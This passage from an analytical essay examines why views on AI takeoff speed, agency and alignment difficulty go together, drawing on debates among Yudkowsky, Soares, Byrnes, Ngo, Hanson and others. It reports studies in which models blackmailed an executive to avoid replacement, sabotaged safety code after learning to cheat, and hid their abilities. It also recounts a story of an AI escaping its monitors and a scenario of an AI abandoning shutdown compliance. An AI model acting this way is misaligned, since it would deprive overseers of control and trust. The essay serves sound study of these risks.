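Byrnes's estimate of how few people agree with him also limits how much belief in a break can explain. In the earlier example, two equally large camps had average answers two standard deviations apart, and the correlation between any two beliefs was 1/2. If one camp contains only 5% of people, the same gap gives a correlation of about 0.16. Belief in a new paradigm may explain why Byrnes disagrees with the rest of the field, but it can't explain why the other 95% disagree with one another. The camps may be closer in size than he thinks, though, because he says many people in the larger one agree, if asked directly, that AI methods might change in important ways.

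### Whether a new paradigm would arrive suddenly

Greenblatt also doubts that a new paradigm would lead to a fast takeoff. In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, he writes that he does not expect the next paradigm to be brain-like, but that this explains only part of the disagreement. Christiano's point about slightly worse versions applies to any paradigm. Researchers would have an inefficient version first, would run it on a huge amount of hardware, and might combine it with LLMs. Greenblatt expects somebody to be automating large parts of AI research on a much bigger cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. A simple idea can also take a long time to get right. He thinks a thirty-page guide could convey the core of how modern LLMs work, yet they took many years of research to develop.

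He also calculates that AlphaZero gained roughly 2 to 4 standard deviations of human Go ability from each tenfold increase in computing. Going from a skilled human to far beyond the best one, about 5.5 standard deviations, would then take about 30 to 300 times as much computing. For AI that is matching top humans more generally, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, so the same gain would need nearly 40,000 times as much computing. A team that started with one graphics card could find 30 more within days, but 40,000 would fill a large data centre.

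Another commenter argues that evolution finds improvements one at a time, so if the brain's algorithm consists of, say, 20 innovations, each must have been useful when it appeared. Researchers who copied some of them should therefore get a partly capable system. Someone else replies that a piece-by-piece copy of a modern steam engine may not work until the last piece is in place, even though engineers developed the engine from cruder machines that did work.

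Byrnes answers that his claim covers only the gap between doing impressive things that LLMs can't do and superintelligence. Cruder versions may well come first, he says, but they won't impress anyone. This makes his claim easier to defend but less interesting. As LLMs improve, a new paradigm has to be better before it counts as impressive, so the gap shrinks however slowly the paradigm develops. Suppose the paradigm would take ten years to climb steadily from useless to superintelligent. If LLMs can already do everything it can do after nine years, onlookers will see a one-year takeoff. But that takeoff would happen in a world full of very capable LLMs, which is hard to reconcile with Byrnes's expectation that superintelligence will arrive in a world not wildly different from today's. Greenblatt makes a related objection, that Byrnes's comparison of LLMs to the Go programs before AlphaGo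 implies LLMs will automate a substantial share of human work first.

### Whether hard alignment depends on a fast takeoff

Byrnes thinks a fast takeoff also makes alignment harder directly, because it leaves almost no chance to test anything resembling the dangerous systems before they exist. Critics and defenders of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) have argued about the same link. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity will get only one attempt at aligning a superintelligence, and will fail because people almost never solve a difficult engineering problem without learning from mistakes.

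In her review *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier objects that the book's argument needs a fast takeoff or some other radical discontinuity. If AI improves continuously, even fairly quickly, people can learn from what goes wrong with earlier systems. She reports that Yudkowsky denies that his arguments depend on a fast takeoff, and says she disagrees.

A MIRI researcher defends the book in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, comparing superintelligence to an asteroid heading for Earth. Engineers have plenty of relevant experience with spacecraft, but they would get only one chance to deflect the asteroid, because a miss would kill everyone. The researcher likewise sees experience with weaker AI as practice on an easier problem, but agrees that a long, slow period of practice would help.

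One commenter on the reply rejected the idea of a single decisive system. He compared AI to genetically engineered people who become more capable as the technology advances and gradually come to run companies and governments. In his view, nobody would ever build "the superhuman" that then seizes the world. He argued that without a fast takeoff, developers can release imperfect systems, see how they fail and fix the problems in the next version. Someone else answered that the argument concerns the first system powerful enough that its failure would mean losing control. If people can contain every failure, no such system ever arrives, so the disagreement is about whether they can.

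The asteroid comparison shows that gradual progress could still end in one decisive attempt, but not that the attempt would fail. If the chance of failure is 95% for people who have never worked with a similar system and 20% for people who have had ten years of practice, "everyone dies" is a fair prediction only for the first group, even though both get only one attempt. Collier makes a similar distinction in the comments on the reply. She withdraws her claim that the book needs a full intelligence explosion, but maintains that it needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" to show that disaster is certain. She would accept the weaker claim that the risk of disaster is unacceptably high without one.

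The commenters disagree about whether the book's own story contains a break. In it, engineers leave an AI called Sable to think for sixteen hours overnight, and it works out how to escape. Defenders reply that Yudkowsky and Soares wrote about an AI that can't improve itself much until humans have already lost, to show that their argument doesn't need an intelligence explosion. They add that the book describes AI models having similar thoughts as early as 2024. But one commenter otherwise sympathetic to the book concedes that Sable develops a new way of thinking overnight, which makes it more capable and defeats the tools that monitor it. The story may therefore still rely on a sudden jump, though one smaller than an intelligence explosion.

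People who agree about takeoff can still disagree about alignment. Byrnes shares Yudkowsky's expectation that superintelligence will emerge suddenly from a small project, but he is less pessimistic about making it safe. Yudkowsky often compares AI training to evolution, which shaped what people want indirectly, by shaping their drives. Byrnes thinks programmers will get to write an AI's drives directly, which removes one of the two steps where things can go wrong. He also thinks a superintelligence could care about how it acts as well as about results. Such an AI might hand power to a careful human process rather than run the world itself, so its values would not have to be exactly right. Byrnes reads Yudkowsky as expecting a superintelligence to care only about results, though a commenter says this misrepresents Yudkowsky.

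None of these reasons concerns the speed of takeoff. Still, the two men share a view of the break and are fairly close on alignment, which both consider hard and expect to fail without new ideas.

### What progress in 2025 and 2026 shows

Collier notes that recent AI progress, though fast, has followed fairly predictable scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the data and computing that go into it. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would take almost no time to go from the abilities of a village idiot to those of Einstein, but it has spent plenty of time in between. This is evidence against a sudden break within the LLM paradigm.

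LLMs have kept improving quickly since her review, but a small, steady improvement in reliability can produce a jump in a single test score that looks like a sudden break. For example, if a task has 50 steps and a model must get every one right, a model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time will complete the task about 8% of the time. If its success rate per step rises to 99%, it will complete the task about 61% of the time.

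These trends are a poor test of Byrnes's view, because they track LLMs and he expects the break to come from a different paradigm. He thinks that paradigm will be a niche research topic, with no visible effect on the trends, until very shortly before superintelligence. In a note he added to *Foom & Doom 1* in July 2026, he argues that when LLMs have improved through a long series of small algorithmic advances, it is because they rely on data and computing in a way that brain-like AGI would not.

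The eventual capabilities of LLMs are a better test of Byrnes's premise. In 2025 he predicted that LLMs would never be able to found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help. His premise becomes a little less likely each time they complete a longer project on their own, and it would become more likely if their progress stalled for a long time.

Recent investment in AI is also some evidence against a sudden break. We would expect companies to invest heavily in AI well before it becomes superhuman if progress is gradual, but there is much less reason to expect this if AI stays unimpressive until a late breakthrough. If the recent investment was twice as likely under gradual progress as under a sudden break, someone who had thought a break and gradual progress equally likely should lower the chance of a break to one in three, while someone who had been 90% sure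 of a break should still be about 82% sure. The evidence is even weaker against Byrnes, who can accept that LLMs are useful enough to attract a great deal of money and still expect a different kind of AI to overtake them.

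## Generality as the source: does one core ability carry over to everything?

Yudkowsky and Soares defend all three beliefs by starting from a claim about intelligence itself, that one compact set of skills lies behind success at almost any hard problem. Their argument doesn't rely on a new kind of AI. Yudkowsky points out that people can design cars even though the brain has no part for designing cars, as it does for vision. A machine that acquired this set of skills would become good at many things at once, including things nobody had trained it to do.

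In September 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo debated this claim with Yudkowsky in a long online conversation that Soares moderated. Ngo was more optimistic than Yudkowsky about alignment, and much of the discussion was about whether ability and agency have to go together.

### How a core would form

Yudkowsky argued that a system which drives red cars very well is very close to one that drives blue cars, because the two problems have almost everything in common. Training might make the system refuse to drive blue cars, but could not make it excellent with one colour and incapable with the other. Similarly, he thinks people underestimate how much proving theorems, doing science and taking over the world have in common.

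Ngo asked why training should produce such general systems rather than other kinds that score equally well. Yudkowsky replied that hard problems contain many subproblems, and that a set of overlapping methods is often easier to find than a separate solution to each. Suppose a separate trick for each problem takes one unit of training, while a general method that solves them all takes 20. Training will favour the tricks if there are ten problems, but the general method if there are a hundred. A narrow system's lack of a core general ability is therefore weak evidence about whether a more capable system will have one.

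However, the argument partly rests on an intuition that Yudkowsky says he has been unable to convey. He compared it to arithmetic, which some people grasp only after many exercises, and said he didn't know which exercises to set. He also told Ngo that people who don't know what different abilities have in common will think them more separate than they are. Ngo answered that ignorance can also make people lump together abilities that are separate. Yudkowsky agreed that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would be too quick to assume that any sentient creature can both see and hear.

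### From the core to a fast takeoff

Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), expects some team to build an AI that can apply its skills far outside its training. It would master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world, probably without special training for its most impressive feats. Humans reached the moon without evolution selecting for good rocket engineers. This generalization is the "sharp left turn" from the ten-level scale of alignment difficulty. The AI would not need to redesign itself, because humans can't redesign their own brains and still far outperform other animals.

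Much of the case for a fast takeoff rests on comparing humans with other animals. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, estimates that humans have roughly four times as much cortex as chimpanzees and in many ways get more than four times the practical benefit. Soares answers objections like Christiano's, that somebody would build a slightly worse AI first, by saying that progress accelerated sharply in the only known case of general intelligence developing. With machines, humans fly faster and higher than any other animal and carry more cargo. But humans had modern brains for many thousands of years before they had aircraft, so the brain alone was not enough, and people also had to accumulate a great deal of knowledge.

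Generality makes progress broad, but not necessarily fast. An AI could get better at everything together over twenty years. A fast takeoff also requires either that a partial core be of little use, or that a system with the core be easy to strengthen. Yudkowsky expects the second. He thinks dangerous AI will have something like a dial, so that running it for longer on more chips makes it more capable. He told Ngo he expected less than five years between roughly human-level AGI and AGI that would destroy the world if somebody turned up the dial, which allows for a takeoff lasting several years.

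### From the core to agency

Ngo thought an AI could understand the world far better than humans do while being much less of an agent. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could do some reasoning without showing much sign of having goals. He argued that humans seek power partly because they evolved in harsh surroundings and in societies that rewarded ambition. An AI that learned to answer questions would not have that history. It might also lose track of what it was doing after a week, because nobody had trained it to work for longer than a few days.

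Yudkowsky replied that hard intellectual work already involves planning. Mathematicians prove smaller results because these lead to the theorem they want, and scientists look for experiments whose outcomes depend on which hypothesis is true. He thought the danger comes from any powerful search for actions that lead to a chosen outcome. Ngo suggested a planner that only solves hypothetical problems. Yudkowsky thought it might be somewhat safer, but pointed out that someone could make it dangerous by giving it the real world as its next hypothetical.

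The core ability would include planning, but a system that plans only when asked a question may have no goals of its own. Yudkowsky conceded that an AI could plausibly surpass humans at proving formal theorems without being an agent, but he objected that such an AI couldn't do anything drastic enough to stop other people from building dangerous AI. This objection is about what it would take to save the world, so someone could reject it and still accept everything he says about intelligence. Developers may well turn planners into agents anyway, because customers want systems that finish whole jobs, but then the agency would come from commercial demand as much as from the core ability.

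Ngo saw a connection between Yudkowsky's views on takeoff and agency. When they resumed their conversation, Ngo agreed that he thought Yudkowsky was wrong "in a related way" about self-improvement and about planning towards outcomes. We would expect this if both beliefs came from the same view of intelligence, but it is only one critic's reading of one person.

### From the core to hard alignment

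Soares compares ability to a well that AI systems slide into, because very different kinds of training teach them the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. These lessons leave a system's goals as a "free parameter." Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), quoted in Byrnes's review of the debate, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, argues that contact with the world corrects false beliefs but not bad goals. Soares's contrast between physics and human values makes the same point.

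Both men use human evolution as their example. Humans evolved hunger and sexual desire because these led to more descendants. Once humans could reason about reproduction, they did not make it their overriding goal, and they invented condoms to prevent it.

Soares also imagines a company called OpenMind, which trains an AI to follow instructions, let its operators shut it down and answer moral questions correctly. The training works, and the company concludes that alignment is easy. Then the AI's abilities spread far beyond its training, and its willingness to be shut down disappears. Staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so the better the AI becomes at planning, the more reason it has to abandon what it learned about shutdown.

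### Hanson's large stock of separate tools

The economist Robin Hanson has disputed the idea of a compact core since 2008, when he and Yudkowsky began a public debate. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he describes intelligence as many tools, none of them fully general. He says living things and industries improve through many small changes, though academics like to reduce a subject to a simple essence. He thinks human language and culture came from several modest improvements to the brain rather than from a new design.

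This view reverses all three conclusions. If AI improves tool by tool, progress should be fairly smooth, as it was in the speed and efficiency of locomotives. A collection of specialised tools needs no central planner with goals that apply everywhere, and people can test each tool as they add it. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson writes that it isn't obvious that capable AIs naturally turn into agents or that their values change radically as they grow. He also doubts that owners who test their AIs heavily would fail to notice such changes. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his estimate that the transition will take roughly a decade, which he considers plenty of time for ordinary testing to find alignment problems.

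Hanson gives Yudkowsky's scenario much less than a 1% chance because it combines so many unlikely assumptions. But the probability of the combination depends on whether the assumptions have a common source. Suppose a sudden broad advance, agency and a radical change of values each have a 20% chance. If they are independent, the chance of all three is 0.8%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that intelligence has a compact core, and that each of the three is 90% likely if it does and 2.5% likely if it doesn't. Each still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance of all three is now about 15%. Two people could therefore assign the same probability to each assumption and still disagree greatly about the danger.

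Later developments have favoured each man on different points. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scores predictions from the debate and concludes that Hanson probably did a little better. Yudkowsky was right to dismiss Cyc, an attempt to build AI from a vast hand-written database of facts, whose approach Hanson admired. But he badly underrated the importance of computing power. Several commenters disagreed with this scoring. Yudkowsky told Ngo that GPT-3 had a simpler design and generalised more widely than he had expected, and that reality was therefore even further from Hanson's position than his own had been.

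Language models combine a general learning method with an enormous stock of learned content, so they only partly fit either picture. The same simple design can learn law, chemistry and programming, as we would expect from Yudkowsky's side of the debate. But it learns each subject from a great deal of relevant text, which is closer to Hanson's view. A person can therefore believe in a general learning method and still expect gradual progress. Expecting a sharp left turn requires the stronger belief that skills learned in some fields will work in very different ones with little new content.

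### Could good values spread as far as abilities?

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, rejects the comparison with human evolution. As *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* summarises his argument, humans pulled ahead of other animals because they could pass on far more of what they learned. Language models already absorb human knowledge in bulk, so Pope sees no reason to expect a second such leap. Byrnes replies that progress also comes from judging which ideas make sense and building on those. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data. An AI that could do this in every field could go far beyond human knowledge. Byrnes wrote in early 2025 that publicly available models could not yet do it to any significant degree.

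Even if abilities do improve suddenly, good behaviour might improve with them. In *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Pope argue that moral judgements appear throughout the text that language models learn from. They think human values are simple enough for AI to learn before it learns anything dangerous. If so, a general system would apply its values to new situations just as it applies its knowledge of physics.

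Soares replies to such arguments that knowing what people value is different from wanting it, just as humans understand what evolution selected them for without making it their goal. For the same reason, he is not reassured when language models answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions.

This answer doesn't show that alignment is hard. If an AI's goal really is a free parameter, general intelligence is as compatible with good goals as with bad ones, and the difficulty depends on how reliably training can set the parameter. Two people could both believe in a compact core while one put the chance of failure at 5% and the other at 95%. They would agree that failure would be disastrous, because a general system would pursue its bad goals in everything it did, so generality makes alignment more important. The shutdown example suggests that generality can also make alignment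 harder, because a system that can plan is harder to correct if its goals are slightly wrong, though a system that wanted what its operators wanted would have no reason to resist them.

Yudkowsky also treats these premises as separate. He lists four theses: that an AI can improve itself very quickly, that minds can have almost any preferences, that human values are complex, and that most goals give an AI reasons to seek resources. He argues that the danger follows from all four together. Belrose and Pope dispute the thesis about complex values, and someone could agree with them and still accept the compact core.

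### What narrow training does to broad behaviour

Experiments can measure how far a model's behaviour spreads beyond its training. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to a request for code with insecure code and doesn't mention the security flaws. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some that said AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a larger set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time.

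Training on the same flawed code did not make the model broadly misaligned when the users in the examples said they needed insecure code for a computer security class, so the code was not enough by itself to cause the misalignment. Something like the character of an assistant who secretly harms users seems to have carried over to other tasks.

Other researchers have found the effect with different training material. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips for extreme sports. They got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and found the effect even in a model with only half a billion parameters. Betley and colleagues reported rates as high as 50% in the version of their original study that *Nature* published in January 2026. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*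 (2025), OpenAI researchers easily restored good behaviour with a few hundred harmless examples.

An Anthropic team led by Monte MacDiarmid studied a more realistic case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Their model learned to cheat on programming tasks like those Anthropic uses in training. When they asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Training on human feedback made it behave well in ordinary chats, but it kept misbehaving on longer tasks it carried out by itself. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of the wider misbehaviour, though the model still cheated.

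Both optimists and pessimists can cite these results as support. An optimist will say that models have learned a connected idea of good and bad conduct, so a little training in good conduct should spread as widely as the bad training did, and that the easy repair supports this. A pessimist will say that a small flaw in training can change a model's behaviour in ways its developers didn't intend, and that they might not get a chance to repair a much more capable model. If both would have given the original result the same probability beforehand, it gives neither a reason to change their estimate of alignment difficulty.

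The experiments are evidence against the view that AI behaviour is a collection of separate habits, since a habit learned in programming should then have stayed there. They also show that values, or something like them, can spread widely without a matching growth in ability. The Anthropic result fits the optimists' view less well than the others, because good behaviour learned in chats did not carry over to the longer tasks. But it is far from a sharp left turn, since the model did not suddenly become more capable and the team found a simple way to prevent most of the problem.

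### How uneven today's abilities are

Ngo observes in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* that AI has met several "grand challenges", including chess, with systems far less general than people had thought necessary. Language models are much more general, but their abilities are still uneven. In July 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that models could complete tasks in programming or mathematics some 40 to 100 times longer than those that involved operating a computer through its screen. Byrnes mentions reports that early reasoning models, trained on problems with checkable answers, improved at science and mathematics but got slightly worse at poetry.

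Epoch AI, a research organisation, found in 2025 that models which do well on one test tend to do well on others, and that a single general dimension accounts for much of the difference between their scores. This resembles Spearman's finding about school marks and has the same weakness as evidence for a single core. Developers usually give their newest models more computing power and better training data in many fields at once, which would raise all the scores even if each field required separate content.

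Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that today's models are uneven. Yudkowsky described GPT-3 as a mass of memorised shallow patterns and suspected that enlarging such models would not be enough to reach AGI. Soares expects the sharp left turn to come later. He says he might change his mind if AI passed certain thresholds of ability without one, though he can't specify them in advance. A commenter on *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* argues that abilities will probably keep growing smoothly, which would let developers fix problems in each generation of models. The reply is that this amounts to predicting that a sharp left turn will never happen because it hasn't happened yet.

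Smooth, uneven progress is better evidence about agency. Yudkowsky expected very capable AI mathematicians and scientists to be close to dangerous agents because he thought their work would draw on the core. Each model that does difficult research in one field but fails at simple tasks in another makes it less likely that such research requires a core that works everywhere.

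## Alienness as the source: will AI minds be designed and familiar, or emergent and strange?

Someone who rejects both a sudden break and a compact core of intelligence can still expect trouble if they think AI will have a strange mind. People who doubt this think developers will mostly choose an AI's motives, or that an AI trained on human writing will pick up motives people recognise.

### The space of possible minds

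In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) traces the idea of a "space of possible minds" to a 1984 paper by Aaron Sloman. Yampolskiy treats every mind as a piece of software and argues that infinitely many are possible.

In 2008, Yudkowsky used the same idea to argue that asking what "AIs" will do is a trick question, because two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia. He drew a map on which all humans fit into a tiny dot, because they share one brain design. The area around the dot held the minds that enhanced humans might grow into, and a far larger region beyond it held other minds.

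Yudkowsky also estimated that a trillion bits can describe roughly 2 to the power of a trillion different minds. Any one of them could be a counterexample to the claim that they all share some trait, such as kindness, or that none of them has it. He concluded that people should avoid saying either "all minds do this" or "no minds do this", and should not predict a machine's behaviour by imagining themselves in its place.

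The number of possible minds suggests that humanlike ones are rare, but they could still be common among the minds people build, because developers don't choose minds at random. Writers don't choose letters at random either, which is why nearly every hundred-letter string in a library makes sense even though nearly all possible ones are gibberish. A pessimist who argues from the number of possible minds also has to show that the way developers make AI would usually produce minds that aren't humanlike.

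### Grown, not crafted

Yudkowsky and Soares try to show this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Resources for Chapter 2*, the online companion to the book's second chapter, "Grown, Not Crafted", contrasts modern AI with handcrafted software. A programmer who writes a tax calculator chooses every rule in it, whereas a company that makes a language model starts with billions of random numbers. A procedure called gradient descent measures how badly the model predicts the next word of a text, shifts every number slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The developers choose the text, the measure of error and the layout of the network, but nobody chooses the final numbers or can tell what the model is doing just by looking at them.

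Training of this kind selects for behaviour, and more than one kind of mind can produce the same behaviour. In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, another part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares contrast an AI that deeply wants to help with one whose odd drives happen to make it helpful under typical conditions. Both would act helpfully almost all the time, and only unusual situations would reveal the difference.

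The view that AI minds will be strange gives some support to the belief that AI will have goals of its own. Yudkowsky and Soares speculate that ChatGPT may be pursuing a particular kind of user satisfaction, or an upbeat rhythm in its replies. But a strange system need not have goals at all. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that image classifiers make mistakes no human would make, and nobody thinks they want anything. Humans do have goals, so someone who expects AI to resemble the people who wrote its training data has more reason to expect agency, perhaps including a wish to survive. If an AI does have goals, alienness makes it more likely that they will be unintended.

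The connection to alignment difficulty is stronger. Yudkowsky and Soares see gaps between what developers think they are asking for and what training rewards, between those rewards and the motives that develop, and between those motives and what the AI does once it has more power. If each of these three steps has an independent 70% chance of going as intended, all three go well about a third of the time. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, they add that even if an AI had a good enough concept of goodness, nobody would know how to grow an AI that pursues that concept and nothing else.

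They also think an AI with values very close to human ones could be disastrous. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* describes a hypothetical superintelligence that has every human value except a preference for novelty. It would have no reason to avoid filling the future with endless repetition.

### The case that AI will be humanlike

The fullest attack on this argument comes from Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all valuable work. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they object to the argument's evidence and theory, and say it is hard to test.

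Yudkowsky and Soares cite six kinds of bad AI behaviour as evidence of "alien drives". An early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed and wrote self-spreading malware. Several models chose to kill a person in a test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet faked results on coding tasks, and Grok praised Nazism and called itself "MechaHitler". ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update, and chatbots have encouraged users' delusions. Barnett and colleagues reply that such behaviour is rare and that all of these failings are recognisably human, including Grok's, because Hitler was human.

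A writer who signs as S.K. answers the essay point by point in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*. S.K.'s best counterexample is a persona of the model GPT-4o that was obsessed with spirals and told users to post about it on Reddit, which is hard to describe as an ordinary human drive. S.K. also argues that Grok's outburst followed from an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, as long as they were well substantiated. Antisemitism is a human failing, but few people would start calling themselves Hitler after reading that instruction. The content of Grok's behaviour was therefore humanlike, but its trigger was strange. The trigger matters more for alignment, because developers need to predict when a system will misbehave.

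Barnett and colleagues also reject the comparison with evolution. Evolution could shape human motives only through genes, which contain none of what a person learns during life. They consider gradient descent closer to how a human brain learns, because it adjusts every connection in the network directly. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will almost certainly come to condemn it too.

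A commenter on the essay replies that developers adjust all those connections through a simple measure of error and a simple updating rule, which would easily fit into DNA. The commenter says that in practice developers choose the measure "on vibes" and see what works. S.K. adds that many societies have condemned extramarital sex without preventing it. Training does differ from evolution, and the difference explains why companies can train such useful products. But being able to adjust every number only helps a developer so much if they don't know which numbers would produce an honest motive and which would produce a convincing imitation of one.

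### Can present behaviour test the idea?

Yudkowsky and Soares regard a chatbot's friendliness as weak evidence, because its makers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues think this reasoning would make any behaviour suspicious. They compare it to suspecting that a coworker's homemade cookies are part of a plot to poison the office, which is possible, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence. They also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee language models and now say their theory was always compatible with them.

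The comparison with a colleague is not very convincing. People trust the cookies because they have long experience of colleagues, whose brains are much like their own. They have no experience of AI systems that could get away with a plot. S.K. points out that no known model could take over the world or live independently of humans, so the absence of attempts is weak evidence about future AI. But if present behaviour is such weak evidence, then the six kinds of bad behaviour are weak evidence too.

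Carlsmith makes the general point that anyone who learns from the cases where AI behaves badly in unfamiliar situations should also learn from the cases where it behaves well. Suppose a trustworthy AI misbehaves in 1% of unusual situations and an alien one in 20%. One misdeed multiplies the odds that the AI is alien by 20, but about 14 good responses in unusual situations cancel this out. Pessimists can still argue that everyday conversations aren't unusual enough to count.

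They also doubt that learning from human text would make a model humanlike. In *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an actress who learns to predict every drunk in a bar. She doesn't get drunk, and if she did, her predictions would get worse. They think a language model likewise learns to predict many people without becoming like any of them.

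But the actress had a character of her own before she entered the bar, while a language model has none before training. Developers also later train it to play one helpful character nearly all the time. Carlsmith, like Belrose and Pope, thinks models learn moral concepts early, and he adds that later training can use these concepts to shape motives. Evolution could not have used a concept of reproductive success this way, because early humans had no such concept. He accepts Soares's distinction between understanding a value and caring about it, but thinks early understanding makes caring more likely.

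### What researchers have found inside and outside the models

The test in which models chose to kill someone comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave sixteen models from several companies control of the email at a fictional company. Each model could learn from the messages that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. In a more extreme version, he was trapped in a dangerously hot server room and the model could cancel the emergency alert. Yudkowsky and Soares report that nine of ten models showed, or at least acted out, a willingness to kill him.

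Blackmail to avoid replacement fits the "human drives" reading better than the alien one. Carlsmith says most bad behaviour so far has served goals people easily understand, such as completing a task, being helpful or staying in operation. The setting may also have led the models to behave like characters in a thriller, since it gave them a secret, a deadline and few other options. Claude Opus 4's results count somewhat against the thriller explanation, because it blackmailed the executive 55% of the time when it stated that the situation was real, but only 7% when it stated that it was in a test. However, a model's statements about what it believes may not be reliable.

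In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal processes by which Claude 3.5 Haiku reached its answers, using a stand-in for the model with parts that are easier to interpret. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated a representation of Texas and then answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced that representation with one for California, it answered "Sacramento". Its arithmetic was less familiar. To add 36 and 59, it used one pathway to estimate the total and another to work out that the last digit was 5. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as children learn at school.

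An optimist will cite the Texas example. A pessimist will cite the model's false account of how it did the sum, since a model that repeats a human explanation of arithmetic might repeat human statements about kindness in the same way. But people also often misdescribe their own thinking. Carlsmith warns that this kind of research favours humanlike findings, presumably because researchers recognise what they already understand. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a system that reasons with familiar concepts could want very unfamiliar things.

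### Whether strangeness makes alignment hard

Even if researchers settled how alien AI is, they still wouldn't know how hard it is to align. One commenter on *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* calls alien preferences a "red herring", because a single superintelligent human with selfish preferences could be just as disastrous. S.K. similarly argues that if AI has human drives, aligning it could be as hard as preventing the Germans from embracing Nazism. Another commenter objects that this is no longer the book's argument. That is fair, but it means someone can expect alignment to be hard without believing that AI will be alien.

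Carlsmith argues that strange motives can be safe. He shares the concern that AI built with current techniques will be alien in important ways, and accepts that if a superintelligence optimised the whole future for slightly wrong values, the result would be roughly worthless to humans. But he thinks developers should aim for AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power. Such an AI needs a reliable aversion to certain actions, and its reasons for that aversion could be quite unlike a human's. Similarly, an image classifier can be reliable enough to use even though it misclassifies some odd pictures that a person would get right.

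He still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on such an aversion in a strange AI smarter than humans, because people would find it harder to predict when the aversion might fail. So he too thinks strangeness makes alignment harder, though by less than Yudkowsky and Soares think. Much of their disagreement is about agency, specifically whether a powerful AI will inevitably pursue long-term goals of its own.

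### From strangeness to a fast takeoff

The argument so far does not depend on how fast AI develops. Developers could grow a strange mind over thirty years, with each version slightly more capable than the last. Yudkowsky and Soares, quoted by Barnett and colleagues, answer people who expect slow progress by comparing AI to dragons that someone is trying to enslave. They say that once the dragons mature, the dragons will "look at each other and nod and then roast you", however slowly they grew. Barnett and colleagues reply that nobody can know this about imaginary animals, and that developers made language models far more controllable by fixing problems in one version after another. The dragon comparison also shows that alienness explains beliefs about takeoff poorly, because it gives a reason to worry even if takeoff is gradual but no reason to expect a fast one.

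The premise that minds unlike ours have large practical advantages could also connect alienness to speed. Yudkowsky (2002) argued that minds in general could have several fundamental advantages over evolved ones. For instance, a program can run on faster chips, and people can copy and edit it. But these advantages come from being software, so a perfect simulation of a human brain would have them too, even though its motives would be entirely human.

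An AI system could also hide its abilities. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the early version of Claude Opus 4 did this in some tests. If a more capable system did it for years and then stopped, people would see a sudden jump even though its abilities had grown steadily. When nobody understands a mind, nobody can rule out either a sudden jump or a long plateau in its abilities, so ignorance should make forecasts less certain in both directions.

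The most promising connection between alienness and fast takeoff is through a new paradigm. In Byrnes's account of brain-like AGI, a new paradigm leads to both alien motives and a fast takeoff, so the takeoff does not follow from the alienness.

In the one-factor model, alignment difficulty might have a loading of 0.9 on alienness, agency 0.5 and takeoff only 0.1. Alignment difficulty and agency would then correlate at 0.45, but takeoff would correlate at only 0.09 with alignment difficulty and 0.05 with agency. Alienness could therefore help explain why people who expect hard alignment also expect AI to have unintended goals. If the same people also expect a fast takeoff, something else must explain most of the connection between takeoff and their other two beliefs.

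## Sources that are not beliefs about AI

The missing explanation may be a difference unrelated to AI, such as what people accept as evidence, how hopeful they are or whom they trust. Any of these could push someone's views on takeoff, agency and alignment difficulty in the same direction.

### Trust in long arguments

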